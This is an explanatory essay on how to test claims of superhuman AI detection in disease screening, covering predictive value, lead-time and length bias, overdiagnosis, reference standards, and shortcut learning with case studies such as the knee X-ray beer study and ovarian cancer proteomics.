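# How to check claims that an AI detects what human experts cannot: lessons from disease screening

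## What a claim of superhuman detection asserts, and the terms needed to test it

To claim superhuman detection is to claim that an AI finds true cases that qualified human experts miss when given the same material. Most such claims come from medicine, where software now reads scans, heart tracings and tissue slides, but people also make them about other hidden faults, such as security flaws in computer code. Screening epidemiology, which studies what happens when health services look for disease in people who feel well, has the longest experience of judging claims like these. Many screening tests have found more disease, and found it sooner, but some of them left the people tested no better off.

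In 2026 the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, reported that its AI had flagged 73% of pancreatic cancers on CT scans that doctors had originally read as normal, a median of about 16 months before diagnosis and at nearly double the rate of specialists rereading the same scans. For a figure like that to matter to a patient, the answer to each of four questions has to be yes:

1. Is the signal real, or is it an artefact, an apparent detection produced by how someone gathered or processed the data?
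2. Is the flagged condition truly present?
3. Did the AI find it earlier than anyone would otherwise have found it?
4. Does finding it change what happens to the person?

An AI can score well without detecting cancer, or detect cancer without making the diagnosis any earlier. Suppose a hospital sends most of its suspected cancer patients to its newest scanner. An AI could learn to recognise that scanner's image texture and score well on the hospital's records without detecting anything about tumours. Or the signal might be biological but come from old scarring in an organ that has no cancer. Or the AI might correctly detect cancer in a patient who already has jaundice and a biopsy booked, so the tumour would be found no sooner than it would have been without the AI.

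The gap between finding disease early and helping patients is the hardest to see in a study of accuracy. The *Cancer Screening Overview (PDQ®)*, a reference summary from the National Cancer Institute, the US government's cancer research agency, describes a Japanese programme that screened infants for neuroblastoma, a childhood cancer. The programme found the cancer in ten times as many infants as were diagnosed in unscreened populations. Deaths from neuroblastoma did not fall, most likely because most of the extra tumours would never have harmed the children. The National Cancer Institute lists two requirements for useful screening: the test must find some cancers before symptoms appear, and earlier treatment must improve the outcome for at least some patients. It calls these "necessary but not sufficient", because proof that screening works requires a fall in deaths from the disease.

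When researchers gave 412 American physicians data on two hypothetical screening tests, about half took the detection of more cancers as proof that a test saved lives, according to the National Cancer Institute's *Crunching Numbers*. Researchers who build medical AI are prone to a similar mistake. In *Artificial Intelligence in Pancreatic Cancer*, a review, Khan, Belhaj and colleagues (2026) separate technical performance, clinical validity, clinical utility and demonstrated benefit to patients, and complain that authors routinely conflate them. They found no study showing that using AI had changed the stage at which doctors diagnose pancreatic cancer, the share of patients who have surgery, or survival.

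### Measures of accuracy

A study needs a reference standard, which is its method for deciding who truly has the condition being tested for. For a breast lump, this is usually a biopsy, in which a pathologist examines a piece of tissue under a microscope. For a scan that looked normal, researchers may instead check whether the person received a cancer diagnosis within, say, the next three years.

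Two measures compare the test with the reference standard. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the test flags, so a test that flags 90 of 100 people with cancer has a sensitivity of 90%. Specificity is the share of people without the condition that the test does not flag. If 1,000 people are free of cancer and the test flags 100 of them, its specificity is also 90%.

Sensitivity and specificity trade off against each other. Most detection systems produce a score, and somebody has to choose the cut-off above which a scan is flagged. A lower cut-off catches more disease but also flags more healthy people. A system that flags every scan has a sensitivity of 100% and is useless. A report that an AI finds twice as many cancers as radiologists therefore means little unless it also says how many healthy people each of them flagged.

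The same trade-off appears when doctors add a second scan. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a Japanese randomised trial in which adding ultrasound to mammography raised the number of cancers found from about 3 to 5 per 1,000 women screened. The extra scan also led to 37 more false-positive recalls and 27 more biopsies per 1,000.

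What a flagged person wants to know is different again: given the flag, how likely is the disease? That is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people who truly have the condition. It depends on sensitivity, on specificity and on prevalence $p$, the share of the tested population who have the disease:

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times p}{\text{sensitivity} \times p + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - p)}$$

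The numerator is the proportion of everyone tested who have the disease and are flagged. The denominator adds the proportion who are flagged but don't have it. As an example, we can give an invented test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity to 10,000 people in two different settings.

| | Prevalence 10% | Prevalence 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 1,000 | 50 |
| Flagged, with the disease | 900 | 45 |
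| Flagged, without the disease | 900 | 995 |
| Positive predictive value | 50% | 4.3% |

The test is the same in both columns. In the first setting, about half of the flagged people are healthy; in the second, about 22 of every 23 are. Healthy people so outnumber sick people in the second setting that a 10% error rate among the healthy produces far more false flags than true ones.

This matters for AI claims because researchers commonly test their systems on collections of scans in which disease is far more common than in any clinic. A predictive value from such a collection reflects the mix of diseased and healthy scans the researchers chose. Higher specificity raises the PPV, but the PPV can still be low when the disease is rare. Khan and colleagues calculate that a test with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, applied at a prevalence of 0.1%, would have a PPV of 8.3%, meaning eleven of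 every twelve people flagged would not have the disease. They also cite a pooled analysis of AI models that predict pancreatic cancer from health records, in which the PPV at population prevalence was consistently below 1%.

A test with a low predictive value can still be useful. The National Cancer Institute puts the false-positive rates of mammography and the PSA blood test for prostate cancer at 5% to 10% per screen, and health services use both widely. How much a false alarm matters depends on the follow-up, which can be as minor as a second blood test or as serious as putting a needle into the pancreas.

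### Screening, time and outcomes

Prevalence also separates screening from ordinary diagnosis. Doctors generally run diagnostic tests on sick people to find the cause of their symptoms, and screening tests on healthy people who probably do not have the disease (Newman and Kohn 2018, *Screening tests*). The same software can help diagnose a man with jaundice and unexplained weight loss, or screen for pancreatic cancer by running automatically on scans that doctors ordered for kidney stones. The second use is screening even if the software's makers call it something else, and its PPV will be much nearer to the right-hand column of the table than to the left. The harms also matter more in screening, because a person who feels well has more to lose from an unnecessary operation.

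Screening also requires some terms for timing. Suppose a woman's breast tumour first becomes visible on a mammogram when she is 58, and she would notice a lump at 61. Her sojourn time, the period when a test can detect the disease but it has not yet caused symptoms, is three years. If a mammogram catches the tumour when she is 60, the lead time, or how much earlier the test finds the disease than she or her doctor otherwise would have, is one year. Length bias is the tendency of screening to pick up slow-growing disease, because it is detectable for longer.

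Sojourn time depends on the test as well as the tumour. An AI that could find this woman's tumour at 56 would lengthen her sojourn time from three years to five. A superhuman detector offers this kind of extension if the claim made for it is true.

An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next is due. For example, a woman might have a clear mammogram in March and find a lump the following winter, a year before her next appointment. Some interval cancers were visible and missed, while others grew quickly between screens. They are a useful check on extra detections because a cancer that would never have caused symptoms would not have become an interval cancer. Wang and colleagues report that adding MRI to mammography for women with extremely dense breasts cut interval cancers from about 5.0 to 2.5 per 1,000 screens. This is evidence that at least some of the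 additional cancers would have caused symptoms, but it does not establish whether the women lived longer.

Measuring the outcome that matters usually takes many years and many thousands of participants, so researchers often measure a surrogate endpoint, an outcome that stands in for it. In screening, cancer stage is commonly used in place of death. But a treatment can improve the surrogate and still increase deaths. Newman and Kohn describe the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, whose investigators gave drugs to heart attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats, a known risk factor for sudden death. The drugs reduced the extra heartbeats, but the death rate was nearly three times as high among patients who received them as among those who didn't. The chapter gives an estimate of 50,000 excess deaths in the United States from this kind of treatment.

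Stage at diagnosis is better supported as a surrogate than extra heartbeats were, because patients with early-stage cancers generally live longer. But some cancers spread quickly regardless of their size at diagnosis, and finding one of these while it is small may not help the patient.

### False positives and overdiagnosis

Overdiagnosis is the detection of real disease that would never have caused symptoms or death in that person's lifetime. People often confuse it with a false positive, in which there is no disease. A woman whose mammogram looks suspicious and whose biopsy turns out benign has had a false positive. A woman of 79 has been overdiagnosed if her mammogram and biopsy correctly show a small, slow-growing breast cancer, but she would have died of heart failure at 84 before the cancer caused any symptoms.

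The first woman learns of the mistake, usually within weeks, but the second woman and her doctors never will. If surgeons remove a harmless cancer, the patient does well afterwards, just as she would if they had removed a dangerous one in time. This is why, as Newman and Kohn observe, treating such disease always appears to cure it. Researchers can estimate how common overdiagnosis is only by comparing groups of people. For breast cancer, Wang and colleagues give a range from about 10% to more than 50%, depending on study design and method.

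False positives count against an AI by lowering its specificity and PPV, but an overdiagnosed cancer counts in its favour as a true positive. A system that was especially good at finding harmless tumours would therefore have excellent accuracy figures. *Using Evidence to Combat Overdiagnosis and Overtreatment* (Moynihan, Henry and Moons, 2014) traces this problem to how researchers usually evaluate tests, which is by checking whether disease is present and not whether it has reached a stage that matters clinically.

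Improving the software does not solve the problem either. Higher specificity means fewer false positives, but earlier detection leaves more time for a person to die of something else before the disease would have become apparent. *Screening and overdiagnosis* gives the general rule that the potential for overdiagnosis grows with lead time. A detector that outperformed every radiologist could therefore produce more overdiagnosis than they do.

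None of this makes screening a bad choice in general. WHO's *A short guide to cancer screening* (2022) reprints the estimates that England's breast screening programme gives to the women it invites: for every 200 women screened, about one avoids death from breast cancer and about three are diagnosed with a cancer that would never have become life-threatening. A woman could reasonably accept or decline those odds, but she could not have worked them out from the test's sensitivity and specificity alone.

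### When the expert is the yardstick

Much medical AI research takes its reference standard from specialists. Researchers show the images to a panel, record the majority reading, and count the AI as correct when it agrees. This is a sensible way to test a system meant to match a competent radiologist and work faster or more cheaply. It does not work for a claim of superhuman detection, because the specialists who set the standard are the people the AI has supposedly outperformed.

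No system can beat a panel of experts when it is scored against the panel's own readings, because every disagreement counts as the system's mistake. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 scans contain an early tumour, and a panel of radiologists finds 40 of the tumours with no false alarms. System A flags the same 40 scans and 30 more, all of which contain tumours that the panel missed. System B flags the same 40 and 30 others, all from healthy people. Scored against the panel's readings, both systems have a sensitivity of 100% and 30 false positives. In fact, A has found 70 of the 100 tumours with no false alarms, while B has found no new tumours and raised 30 false alarms. Counting every disagreement as a discovery would not help, because B would then score as well as A.

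*Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of AI for spotting inflammation around the tips of tooth roots on dental images, cites an expert label with a sensitivity of 0.27 when checked against tissue, meaning it missed nearly three-quarters of the true cases. The review also compares five sets of guidelines for reporting such studies. All five call for a description of the reference method and the people who applied it, but none covers whether those people reached their labels independently of the test under study. A paper can therefore satisfy every item even if its reference standard is just another reading of the same image.

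A superhuman claim therefore needs a reference standard that is independent of both the AI and the experts, such as tissue, a more sensitive test, or what later happened to the patient. Each has its own difficulties, and using different standards for different patients can be worse than using one for everyone. Newman and Kohn describe what happens when people with a positive test get a biopsy and people with a negative test get only follow-up. If someone has a dormant tumour, the AI is counted as correct whichever answer it gives. If it flags the scan, the biopsy finds cancer and the study records a true positive. If it does not, nobody takes a biopsy, the person stays well for years, and the study records a true negative.

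## Models of screening: why earlier detection can look like longer life

People often judge early detection by five-year survival, the share of patients still alive five years after diagnosis. In the survey of 412 American physicians, 76% took better five-year survival as proof that a screening test saves lives, according to the National Cancer Institute. 81% said the same of lower mortality, which is the only one of the two measures that does prove it. The physicians were also three times as likely to recommend a test backed by survival figures as one backed by mortality figures.

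*Deceptive Measures of “Success” in Early Cancer Detection* (2024) explains that survival is a proportion of the people who have a diagnosis, while mortality is a rate in the whole population. Screening changes who receives a diagnosis and when, so it can raise survival without preventing any deaths. The review also notes that England's health service uses survival in one of its cancer goals, which is for 55,000 more people a year to live at least five years after diagnosis.

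### Lead time

Suppose a man sees a doctor about a cough at 67, learns that he has lung cancer, and dies of it at 70, three years after his diagnosis. If a scan had found the tumour when he was 63 and treatment had made no difference, he would still have died at 70, but seven years after his diagnosis. In a group of men like him, scanning would raise five-year survival from 0% to 100%, even though the men would live no longer and would only learn of their cancer four years earlier.

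We can write the survival that a hospital records for a screened patient as

$$Z = L + X$$

where $L$ is the lead time and $X$ is the time from when symptoms would have led to a diagnosis until death. If early treatment works, $X$ gets longer. But an unscreened patient's recorded survival is $X$ alone, so a comparison of the two groups credits the test with $L$ even if $X$ has not changed.

Donald Berry, a biostatistician at MD Anderson Cancer Center, told the National Cancer Institute about an oncologist who was sure mammography was highly effective. He said that twenty years earlier his breast cancer patients had died within five years, and now they were still coming to see him after 15. Berry replied that lead time could account for the whole difference.

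If doctors acted on every flag from the Mayo Clinic's pancreatic cancer AI and treatment had no effect, patients' recorded survival would still grow by roughly 16 months, the median time between the AI's flag and clinical diagnosis.

### Length bias

Suppose 100 fast-growing and 100 slow-growing tumours become detectable in a population each year. The fast ones cause symptoms after one year and the slow ones after four. On any given day, about 100 fast tumours from the past year and about 400 slow ones from the past four years are detectable but have not yet caused symptoms. A perfect test given to everyone that day would find four slow tumours for every fast one, although the two kinds arise equally often.

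In general, the chance that a single screen catches a tumour is proportional to the tumour's sojourn time. If $f(x)$ is the distribution of sojourn times among all tumours and $\mu$ is their mean, the distribution among the tumours that the screen finds is

$$g(x) = \frac{x\,f(x)}{\mu}$$

In the example, the mean sojourn time is 2.5 years among all tumours and 3.4 years among those found. Berry (2008), in *The screening mammography paradox*, compares this to reaching into a newly opened bag of potato chips, where you are more likely to pick a big one. Repeating the screen weakens the effect. A perfect test every two years would catch half of the one-year tumours and all of the four-year ones, a ratio of 1 to 2.

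Length bias distorts survival only if tumours that grow slowly before symptoms also tend to be less deadly afterwards. If ten-year survival, counted from the onset of symptoms, is 20% for the fast tumours and 80% for the slow ones, the average without screening is 50%. Among the tumours found by the single screen, it is 68%, because four-fifths of them are slow. Treatment doesn't contribute to this gap, and neither does lead time, because survival is counted from symptoms for everyone.

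Roso-Llorach, Forné and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the impact of early detection biases on breast cancer survival*, simulated 100,000 Catalan women to estimate the size of these biases. With screening every two years from age 50 to 68, the cancers found by screening had a mean sojourn time of 5.2 years, compared with 1.2 years for interval cancers. When the researchers assumed that screening had no benefit, lead time alone added more than four years to the median survival of women with screen-detected cancer; length bias added nothing if sojourn time and later survival were unrelated, about 1.4 years if they were weakly related, and about 2.8 years if they were somewhat more strongly related.

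Berry considers length bias more important than lead time bias, at least in breast cancer. *A stochastic model for calibrating the survival benefit* provides some support for this view, using data from a Swedish mammography trial. Screening appeared to cut breast cancer deaths by 57% over 25 years, but only by 30% after correction for both biases. Lead time accounted for about 12 of the 27 percentage points of exaggeration, and length bias for about 15. Length bias is hard to measure because it depends on how a tumour's growth before symptoms relates to its behaviour afterwards, and doctors treat the tumours they find instead of watching them.

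### Overdiagnosis as a race between two events

A test may find a lesion in someone who feels well. Without the test, either the lesion would have caused symptoms or the person would have died of something else first. Statisticians call these two outcomes competing risks, and the second is a case of overdiagnosis.

Suppose symptoms would appear at a constant rate $a$ per year and death from other causes comes at a constant rate $m$. The chance that neither has happened by time $t$ is $e^{-(a+m)t}$. Adding up the chance of death at each moment, while neither event has yet happened, gives the overdiagnosed share:

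$$\int_0^\infty m\,e^{-(a+m)t}\,dt = \frac{m}{a+m}$$

If $m = 0.05$ and $a = 0.1$, so that symptoms are ten years away on average, the share is 0.05/0.15, or 33%. If an AI finds lesions further from symptoms in the same people, with $a = 0.05$, the share rises to 50%.

The result depends heavily on age. Brentnall, Rebolj and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Age on Prostate Cancer Overdiagnosis*, report that an average English man has a 10% chance of dying within 15 years if he is 50, 49% if he is 70 and 89% if he is 80. Converting these into average yearly rates and putting them into the formula gives:

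| Age at detection | $m$ | Overdiagnosed, older test ($a = 0.1$) | Overdiagnosed, earlier-detecting AI ($a = 0.05$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.007 | 7% | 12% |
| 70 | 0.045 | 31% | 47% |
| 80 | 0.147 | 60% | 75% |

Constant rates are a simplification, because death rates climb with age and cancers do not surface at a steady rate. Brentnall and colleagues made a more realistic estimate for the PSA blood test, using data from CAP, a British trial that invited about 196,000 men to a single test. They estimated how quickly the cancers found by the test would have surfaced without it, and combined this with English death rates. They estimated that 16% of men whose cancer was found at 50 would not have been diagnosed within 15 years without the test. The figure was 32% at 70 and 58% at 80. These figures overestimate overdiagnosis if some of the cancers would have taken more than 15 years to surface.

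*Impact of patients' age and comorbidities on prostate cancer overdiagnosis* isolates the effect of earlier detection by varying the assumed lead time for the same 1,070 patients. The median probability of overdiagnosis was 7.1% with a lead time of 5 years, 26.6% with 10 years and 41.3% with 15 years.

An overdiagnosis rate averaged over everything an AI finds can also understate the rate among its extra detections, which are the ones that a claim of superhuman detection is about. A better detector would normally find the lesions that the older test finds, plus some at an earlier stage. Suppose lesions at the earlier stage take ten years on average to reach the stage that the older test can see, and another ten to cause symptoms, with $m$ still at 0.05. A person with an earlier-stage lesion has a two-thirds chance of surviving each stage, so the chance of reaching symptoms is 4/9. The overdiagnosed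 share is therefore 56% among the lesions that only the AI can find, compared with 33% among those that both can find.

Some lesions would never cause symptoms however long the person lived. If a proportion $p$ of the detected lesions are like this, the overdiagnosed share becomes

$$p + (1-p)\,\frac{m}{a+m}$$

Researchers disagree about whether overdiagnosed breast cancers are mostly dormant or mostly slow-growing. *Overdetection of Breast Cancer* cites an American estimate that 15% of cancers found by screening every two years are overdiagnosed. One-third of these are dormant, and two-thirds grow too slowly to cause symptoms before the woman dies of something else. *Estimating lead time and overdiagnosis in cancer screening programmes* (Vratanar and Pohar Perme, 2026) puts the total at 33% for Slovenia's programme, including 30 percentage points for cancers that would not have progressed.

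If dormant lesions are the main source of overdiagnosis, a more sensitive AI detector does most harm by revealing more of them, and the extra lead time on growing tumours does little harm. If deaths from other causes are the main source, the extra lead time itself causes the harm, especially in older patients.

Changing the rule for acting on a finding can reduce both overdiagnosis and the number of deaths that screening prevents. In a model of lung cancer screening with CT, *Trade-off between benefits, harms and economic efficiency* found that following up smaller nodules might increase overdiagnosis, mostly of slow-growing tumours. Waiting three months and acting only on how fast a nodule had grown reduced overdiagnosis considerably, but the programme prevented fewer deaths.

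Overdiagnosis also inflates survival. Suppose 1,000 people have a cancer with a ten-year survival of 40%, so that 600 die of it within ten years. A new test adds 1,000 overdiagnosed people, none of whom die of the cancer. If we count only cancer deaths, ten-year survival rises to 1,400 out of 2,000, or 70%, even though the same 600 people die.

The Mayo Lung Project was a randomised trial of lung cancer screening that ran from 1971 to 1986 among male smokers aged 45 or over. *Exploring the uncertainties of early detection results* (Shi, Tian and colleagues, 2011) reports that survival after diagnosis increased but lung cancer mortality did not fall. Judged by survival alone, the screening would have looked like a success. Researchers have offered several explanations for the result, including overdiagnosis and a chance difference in risk between the two groups of men.

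### Correcting survival for lead time

Many researchers have only registry data, which record how long patients lived after diagnosis, so they try to remove lead-time bias afterwards. One option is to subtract the average lead time, say three years, from the survival of every patient whose cancer was found by screening. Berry objects that nobody knows whether three years is right in a given setting. Subtracting three years also makes no sense for a woman whose doctors have followed her for only two.

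In 2008 the British statistician Stephen Duffy and colleagues published a now widely used correction that depends on each patient's follow-up. It assumes that sojourn times are exponentially distributed with rate $r$, so their mean is $1/r$. A tumour that has been detectable for five years is then no more likely to cause symptoms next month than one that became detectable yesterday. The time from screen detection to symptoms therefore has the same distribution as the whole sojourn time.

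If sojourn times are exponential, the mean lead time of screen-detected cancers equals the mean sojourn time, as *Estimate of overdiagnosis of breast cancer due to mammography* notes. This holds even though a screen catches a tumour partway through its sojourn, because of length bias. The tumours that a single screen catches have sojourn times that average twice the overall mean, and the screen catches them halfway through on average.

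Consider a patient who is still alive $t$ years after a screen found her cancer. Her lead time $L$ might be longer than $t$, but it cannot account for more than $t$ years of her follow-up. The amount to subtract is the expected value of whichever is smaller:

$$E[\min(L,t)] = \int_0^t e^{-rs}\,ds = \frac{1-e^{-rt}}{r}$$

If she died of the cancer at time $t$, the method takes it that symptoms would have appeared before her death, so her lead time must have been shorter than $t$. The amount to subtract is the average of the lead times that meet this condition:

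$$E[L \mid L<t] = \frac{1-e^{-rt}-rt\,e^{-rt}}{r\,(1-e^{-rt})}$$

With a mean sojourn time of four years ($r = 0.25$) and $t = 5$, a woman still alive at five years loses about 2.9 years of follow-up, leaving 2.1. A woman who died at five years loses about 2.0, leaving 3.0. The survivor loses more because her lead time may have been longer than five years.

Researchers can easily apply the wrong formula. *Association of cancer screening and residing in a coal-polluted East Asian region* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2020) gives only the formula for survivors and describes subtracting its result for every patient whose lung cancer was found by screening. For patients who died, this subtracts too much and makes screening look worse than it should.

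de Munck, Eijkelboom and colleagues (2023), in *Method of primary breast cancer detection and the disease-free interval*, used the correction on 6,215 Dutch women diagnosed in 2005, measuring how long they went without a recurrence or a new cancer in the other breast. With a mean sojourn time of 4.3 years, ten years of recurrence-free follow-up shrank to 6.1. Before correction, the hazard ratio was 0.56, meaning that women with screen-detected cancer had recurrences at 56% of the rate of other patients. After correction it was 0.77. Nearly half of the apparent advantage had gone.

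*Lead-Time Corrected Effect on Breast Cancer Survival in Germany* (Schumann, Hadwiger and colleagues, 2024) compared deaths from any cause among women with screen-detected and symptomatic breast cancer. The raw hazard ratio was 0.23, which would be a very large benefit if it were real. Correcting for lead time raised it to 0.36, and also adjusting for age, tumour grade and stage raised it to 0.84. The last figure is hard to interpret because adjusting for stage removes some of the bias but, if screening saves lives by catching cancers at an earlier stage, also removes some of the real benefit.

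Roso-Llorach and colleagues tested four published correction methods in a simulation where they knew the true answer, and Duffy's was one of the two most accurate overall. But they drew the simulated sojourn times from exponential distributions, so their result shows that the method works when its main assumption is roughly true, but not whether real tumours behave that way.

### Testing how much length bias would matter

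Length bias has no similar formula, because registries do not record how fast a tumour was growing before it was found. Duffy and colleagues suggested a sensitivity analysis, in which researchers assume various amounts of bias and check whether the benefit remains. They suppose two hidden groups of tumours, one less deadly and more likely to be found by screening than the other.

In an invented example, patients with screen-detected cancer are half as likely to die as other patients, after correction for lead time. Half of all cancers are slow-growing, and screening finds half of all cancers. If screening is twice as likely to find slow tumours as fast ones, slow tumours make up two-thirds of the screen-detected cancers and one-third of the rest. If they are also half as likely to kill, this difference in mix would produce a relative risk of 0.8 even if screening did nothing. Dividing 0.5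 by 0.8 to correct for the mix gives a relative risk of about 0.63, so most of the benefit remains.

If slow tumours are four times as likely to be found and a quarter as likely to kill, the mix of tumours alone produces a relative risk of 0.47, enough to explain the whole advantage.

Researchers repeat this for many combinations and report the range of results. Yang and colleagues, for instance, drew random values for the share of aggressive tumours and for the difference in deadliness. The analysis is useful when only an implausibly strong bias could remove the benefit. When a moderate bias would be enough, the analysis cannot show whether that bias exists, because nobody has observed the two groups.

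Assumed values that seem extreme for mammography might be realistic for an AI that picks up faint, slow-growing lesions.

### What a new detector does to the corrections

The lead-time correction needs a mean sojourn time, which researchers usually take from earlier studies. For their main analysis, Schumann and colleagues used 3.7 and 3.9 years for two age groups, from a paper published in 2000, before digital mammography changed the test's sensitivity. When they tried two newer estimates on the same women, the fully adjusted hazard ratio was 0.73 with the shorter sojourn times and 0.90 with the longer one. The confidence interval for the 0.90 result ran from 0.80 to 1.01, so the data were compatible with no benefit.

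Because sojourn time depends on the test, researchers need to estimate it separately for a more sensitive AI. Suppose an AI doubles the mean sojourn time from four years to eight, but researchers still use four. For a patient alive after ten years, they would subtract 3.7 years instead of 5.7, and wrongly count the other two years as a benefit of the AI. The earlier the AI could find disease, the larger this error would be.

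The number of detectable tumours present at any time equals the number that arise each year multiplied by their mean sojourn time. This relationship underlies length bias and also gives one common way to estimate the mean sojourn time. *A note on the catch-up time method* describes this estimate, calculated by dividing the detection rate at a first screen by the yearly incidence without screening. If doctors would normally diagnose 2 cancers per 1,000 people each year and a first screen finds 8 per 1,000, the estimated mean sojourn time is four years.

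Suppose an AI then finds 12 per 1,000. It may be detecting the same cancers earlier, with a mean sojourn time of six years, which gives doctors two more years to act. Or the mean sojourn time may still be four years, and the 4 additional detections per 1,000 are all overdiagnosed, because they are dormant lesions that would never have caused symptoms. The detection rate is the same in both cases, so telling them apart takes years of follow-up to see whether later diagnoses fall.

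Vratanar and Pohar Perme encountered this ambiguity in real data. When they assumed that every screen-detected cancer in Slovenia would have progressed, they estimated a mean lead time of 3.8 years. When they allowed for some that would not, they estimated a mean lead time of 1.8 years and that 30% of the cancers would never progress. If other causes kill 1% of the women each year, the formula for the overdiagnosed share gives about 4% under the first assumption and 31% under the second.

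Vratanar and Pohar Perme could choose between the two because the model with dormant cancers fitted the data clearly better. *Evaluation of the Slovenian Breast Cancer Screening Programme* also reports a short lead time, using a different model, of tumour growth, based on Swedish data. Its median was 1.23 years, very close to the median of 1.25 for an exponential distribution with a mean of 1.8. But Vratanar and Pohar Perme had about 15,000 cancers, and their simulations suggest that stable estimates typically need a few thousand in each group. The makers of a new AI will have nowhere near this much data for years, and may never have it for a rare cancer.

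Even with the correct mean, the formula would give the wrong correction if lead times didn't follow an exponential distribution, and for prostate cancer they don't seem to. Brentnall and colleagues' figures imply that, without screening, at most about 20% of the cancers found in the CAP trial would have been diagnosed within five years, and about 88% within 15. An exponential distribution that reaches 88% at 15 years would put 51% within the first five. The 15-year figure is uncertain and could be as low as 73%, but an exponential distribution would still put 36% within five years. For a man alive five years after his diagnosis, the exponential formula would subtract about 3.6 years, while the trial data suggest that nearly all five were lead time.

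An AI could create the same problem in other cancers. If it made every tumour detectable two years sooner, few of the tumours that only the AI could find would be within months of causing symptoms. The correction assumes an exponential distribution, which always includes many such tumours, so it would subtract too little in the early years of follow-up. Those are the only years for which data exist when an AI is new.

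## Experiments that expose false signals: shortcuts, batch effects and negative controls

Corrections for lead time and length bias apply only if the AI has found disease. A model that relies on a shortcut, such as recognising a hospital's newest scanner, can score well without finding any. Researchers can test for this with a negative control, a task with no real sign of the condition to detect. If the model still scores well, it must be using something other than the condition.

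### Knee X-rays and beer

Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024), in *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research*, tried this with knee X-rays. They used more than 25,000 images from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a research collection funded by the US government, according to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*. They trained a standard image-recognition network to predict which patients avoided beer and which avoided refried beans, although nothing in a knee joint reveals either habit.

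Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* reports an AUC of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans. The AUC, or area under the curve, summarises a model's performance across every cut-off. If we pick at random one patient who avoids beer and one who drinks it, an AUC of 0.73 means the model has a 73% chance of giving the higher score to the one who avoids it. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would reach 1.0.

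The models were using features such as the make of the X-ray machine and the clinic where the image was taken. In a separate paper on the same collection, *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) trained a network to identify the clinical centre an X-ray came from, and it was right more than 95% of the time. The centres also had different kinds of patients.

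These two facts are enough to produce a good score. Suppose two centres each have 1,000 patients, and 70% of patients avoid beer at the first but only 30% at the second. A model that recognises only the centre gives every patient at the first a higher score than every patient at the second. If we pick one abstainer and one drinker at random, there is a 49% chance that the abstainer is from the first centre and the drinker from the second, so the model ranks them correctly. There is a 42% chance that they are from the same centre, so their scores are tied, which counts as half right. The AUC is therefore 0.49 + 0.21 = 0.70, close to the real result for beer.

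The researchers tried to remove the differences between centres and machines, but the models learned other patterns. *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, a statement from the researchers' own institution, Dartmouth Health, calls the attempts only marginally successful. Hill said that a model prevented from learning one of these features will learn another that it had not used before. A network could also learn to predict the year an X-ray was taken.

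Some of the shortcuts may also have been in the patients' bodies. Men's and women's knees differ, and if men and women drink different amounts of beer, a model that recognises sex will predict beer drinking better than chance. Giving every clinic the same scanner would not remove this shortcut.

A claim to detect a hidden disease in these X-rays with an AUC of 0.7 would be no more impressive than the result for beer. But the experiment does not prove that any particular disease model relies on a shortcut. As the researchers point out, showing that a model can learn a feature shows only that a model trained for another task might use it.

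### A blood test for ovarian cancer

Nobody would believe that knees show whether a person likes beans, so if a model appears to predict this from knees, people will suspect a shortcut. A shortcut is much easier to mistake for a discovery when the label is a disease.

Petricoin, Ardekani and colleagues (2002) reported that they could identify ovarian cancer from proteins in blood serum. Their mass spectrometer, which sorts molecules by the ratio of mass to electric charge (m/z), gave 15,200 readings per sample. A search algorithm tried small sets of readings on samples from 50 women with cancer and 50 without, keeping and recombining the most successful sets until it found five readings that separated the two groups completely. The researchers then tested the pattern on 116 new samples without telling the operators which came from women with cancer. It flagged all 50 cancers, including 18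 at the earliest stage, and only 3 of the 66 other samples.

The positive predictive value was 94% in this group, where nearly half of the women had cancer, but would be about 2% at a prevalence of 0.1%.

A pattern that separates 100 women by chance will probably fail on the next 116, so testing on new samples guards against luck, but not against a fault in how the laboratory handled both sets.

The researchers posted their raw data online. They later added two more data sets from the same kind of instrument, and one from an instrument with higher resolution, with results at least as good. This allowed statisticians at MD Anderson Cancer Center to check the work. Baggerly, Coombes and Morris (2007), in *Bias, Randomization, and Ovarian Proteomic Data*, describe different problems in different data sets:

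- In the original data, a subset of the samples had clearly not been in random order, although the 2002 paper described cases and controls as intermingled.
- In the third data set, two readings were enough to separate cancers from controls perfectly. One was at an m/z of 2.79, far lighter than a single amino acid, where the instrument should record only noise. Eighteen readings chosen at random also gave near-perfect separation.
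- In the high-resolution data, the laboratory had run all the controls before all the cancers, and a machine breakdown had mostly affected the later samples.

The reading at 2.79 works as a negative control. If cancers and controls differ even where there are no proteins to measure, the laboratory probably treated the two groups differently, and that could affect every other reading too. Baggerly and colleagues also checked 18 readings that separated the groups in the second data set. A real sign of cancer should differ in the same direction in both sets, but 13 of the 18 reversed in the third, so a protein that was higher in cancer patients in one set was higher in healthy women in the other.

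Petricoin's group replied that the low readings might reflect unfamiliar biology, and that they had mixed the samples in the third data set at random. But by December 2004 they had stated on their own website that those samples were not randomised. They defended the order of the high-resolution samples as planned. Baggerly and colleagues answered that a claim of 100% sensitivity and specificity means little when run order alone could explain it. They blamed the design of the experiments rather than the technology, and did not conclude that blood proteins are useless for finding ovarian cancer.

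Meanwhile Correlogic Systems, a company whose staff had co-written the 2002 paper, was preparing to sell a test called OvaCheck. *Lessons from controversy* (2005) reports that concerns about reliability delayed a launch planned for early 2004. That July, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told the company in its *Letter to Correlogic Systems, Inc* (2004) that the software needed approval before sale.

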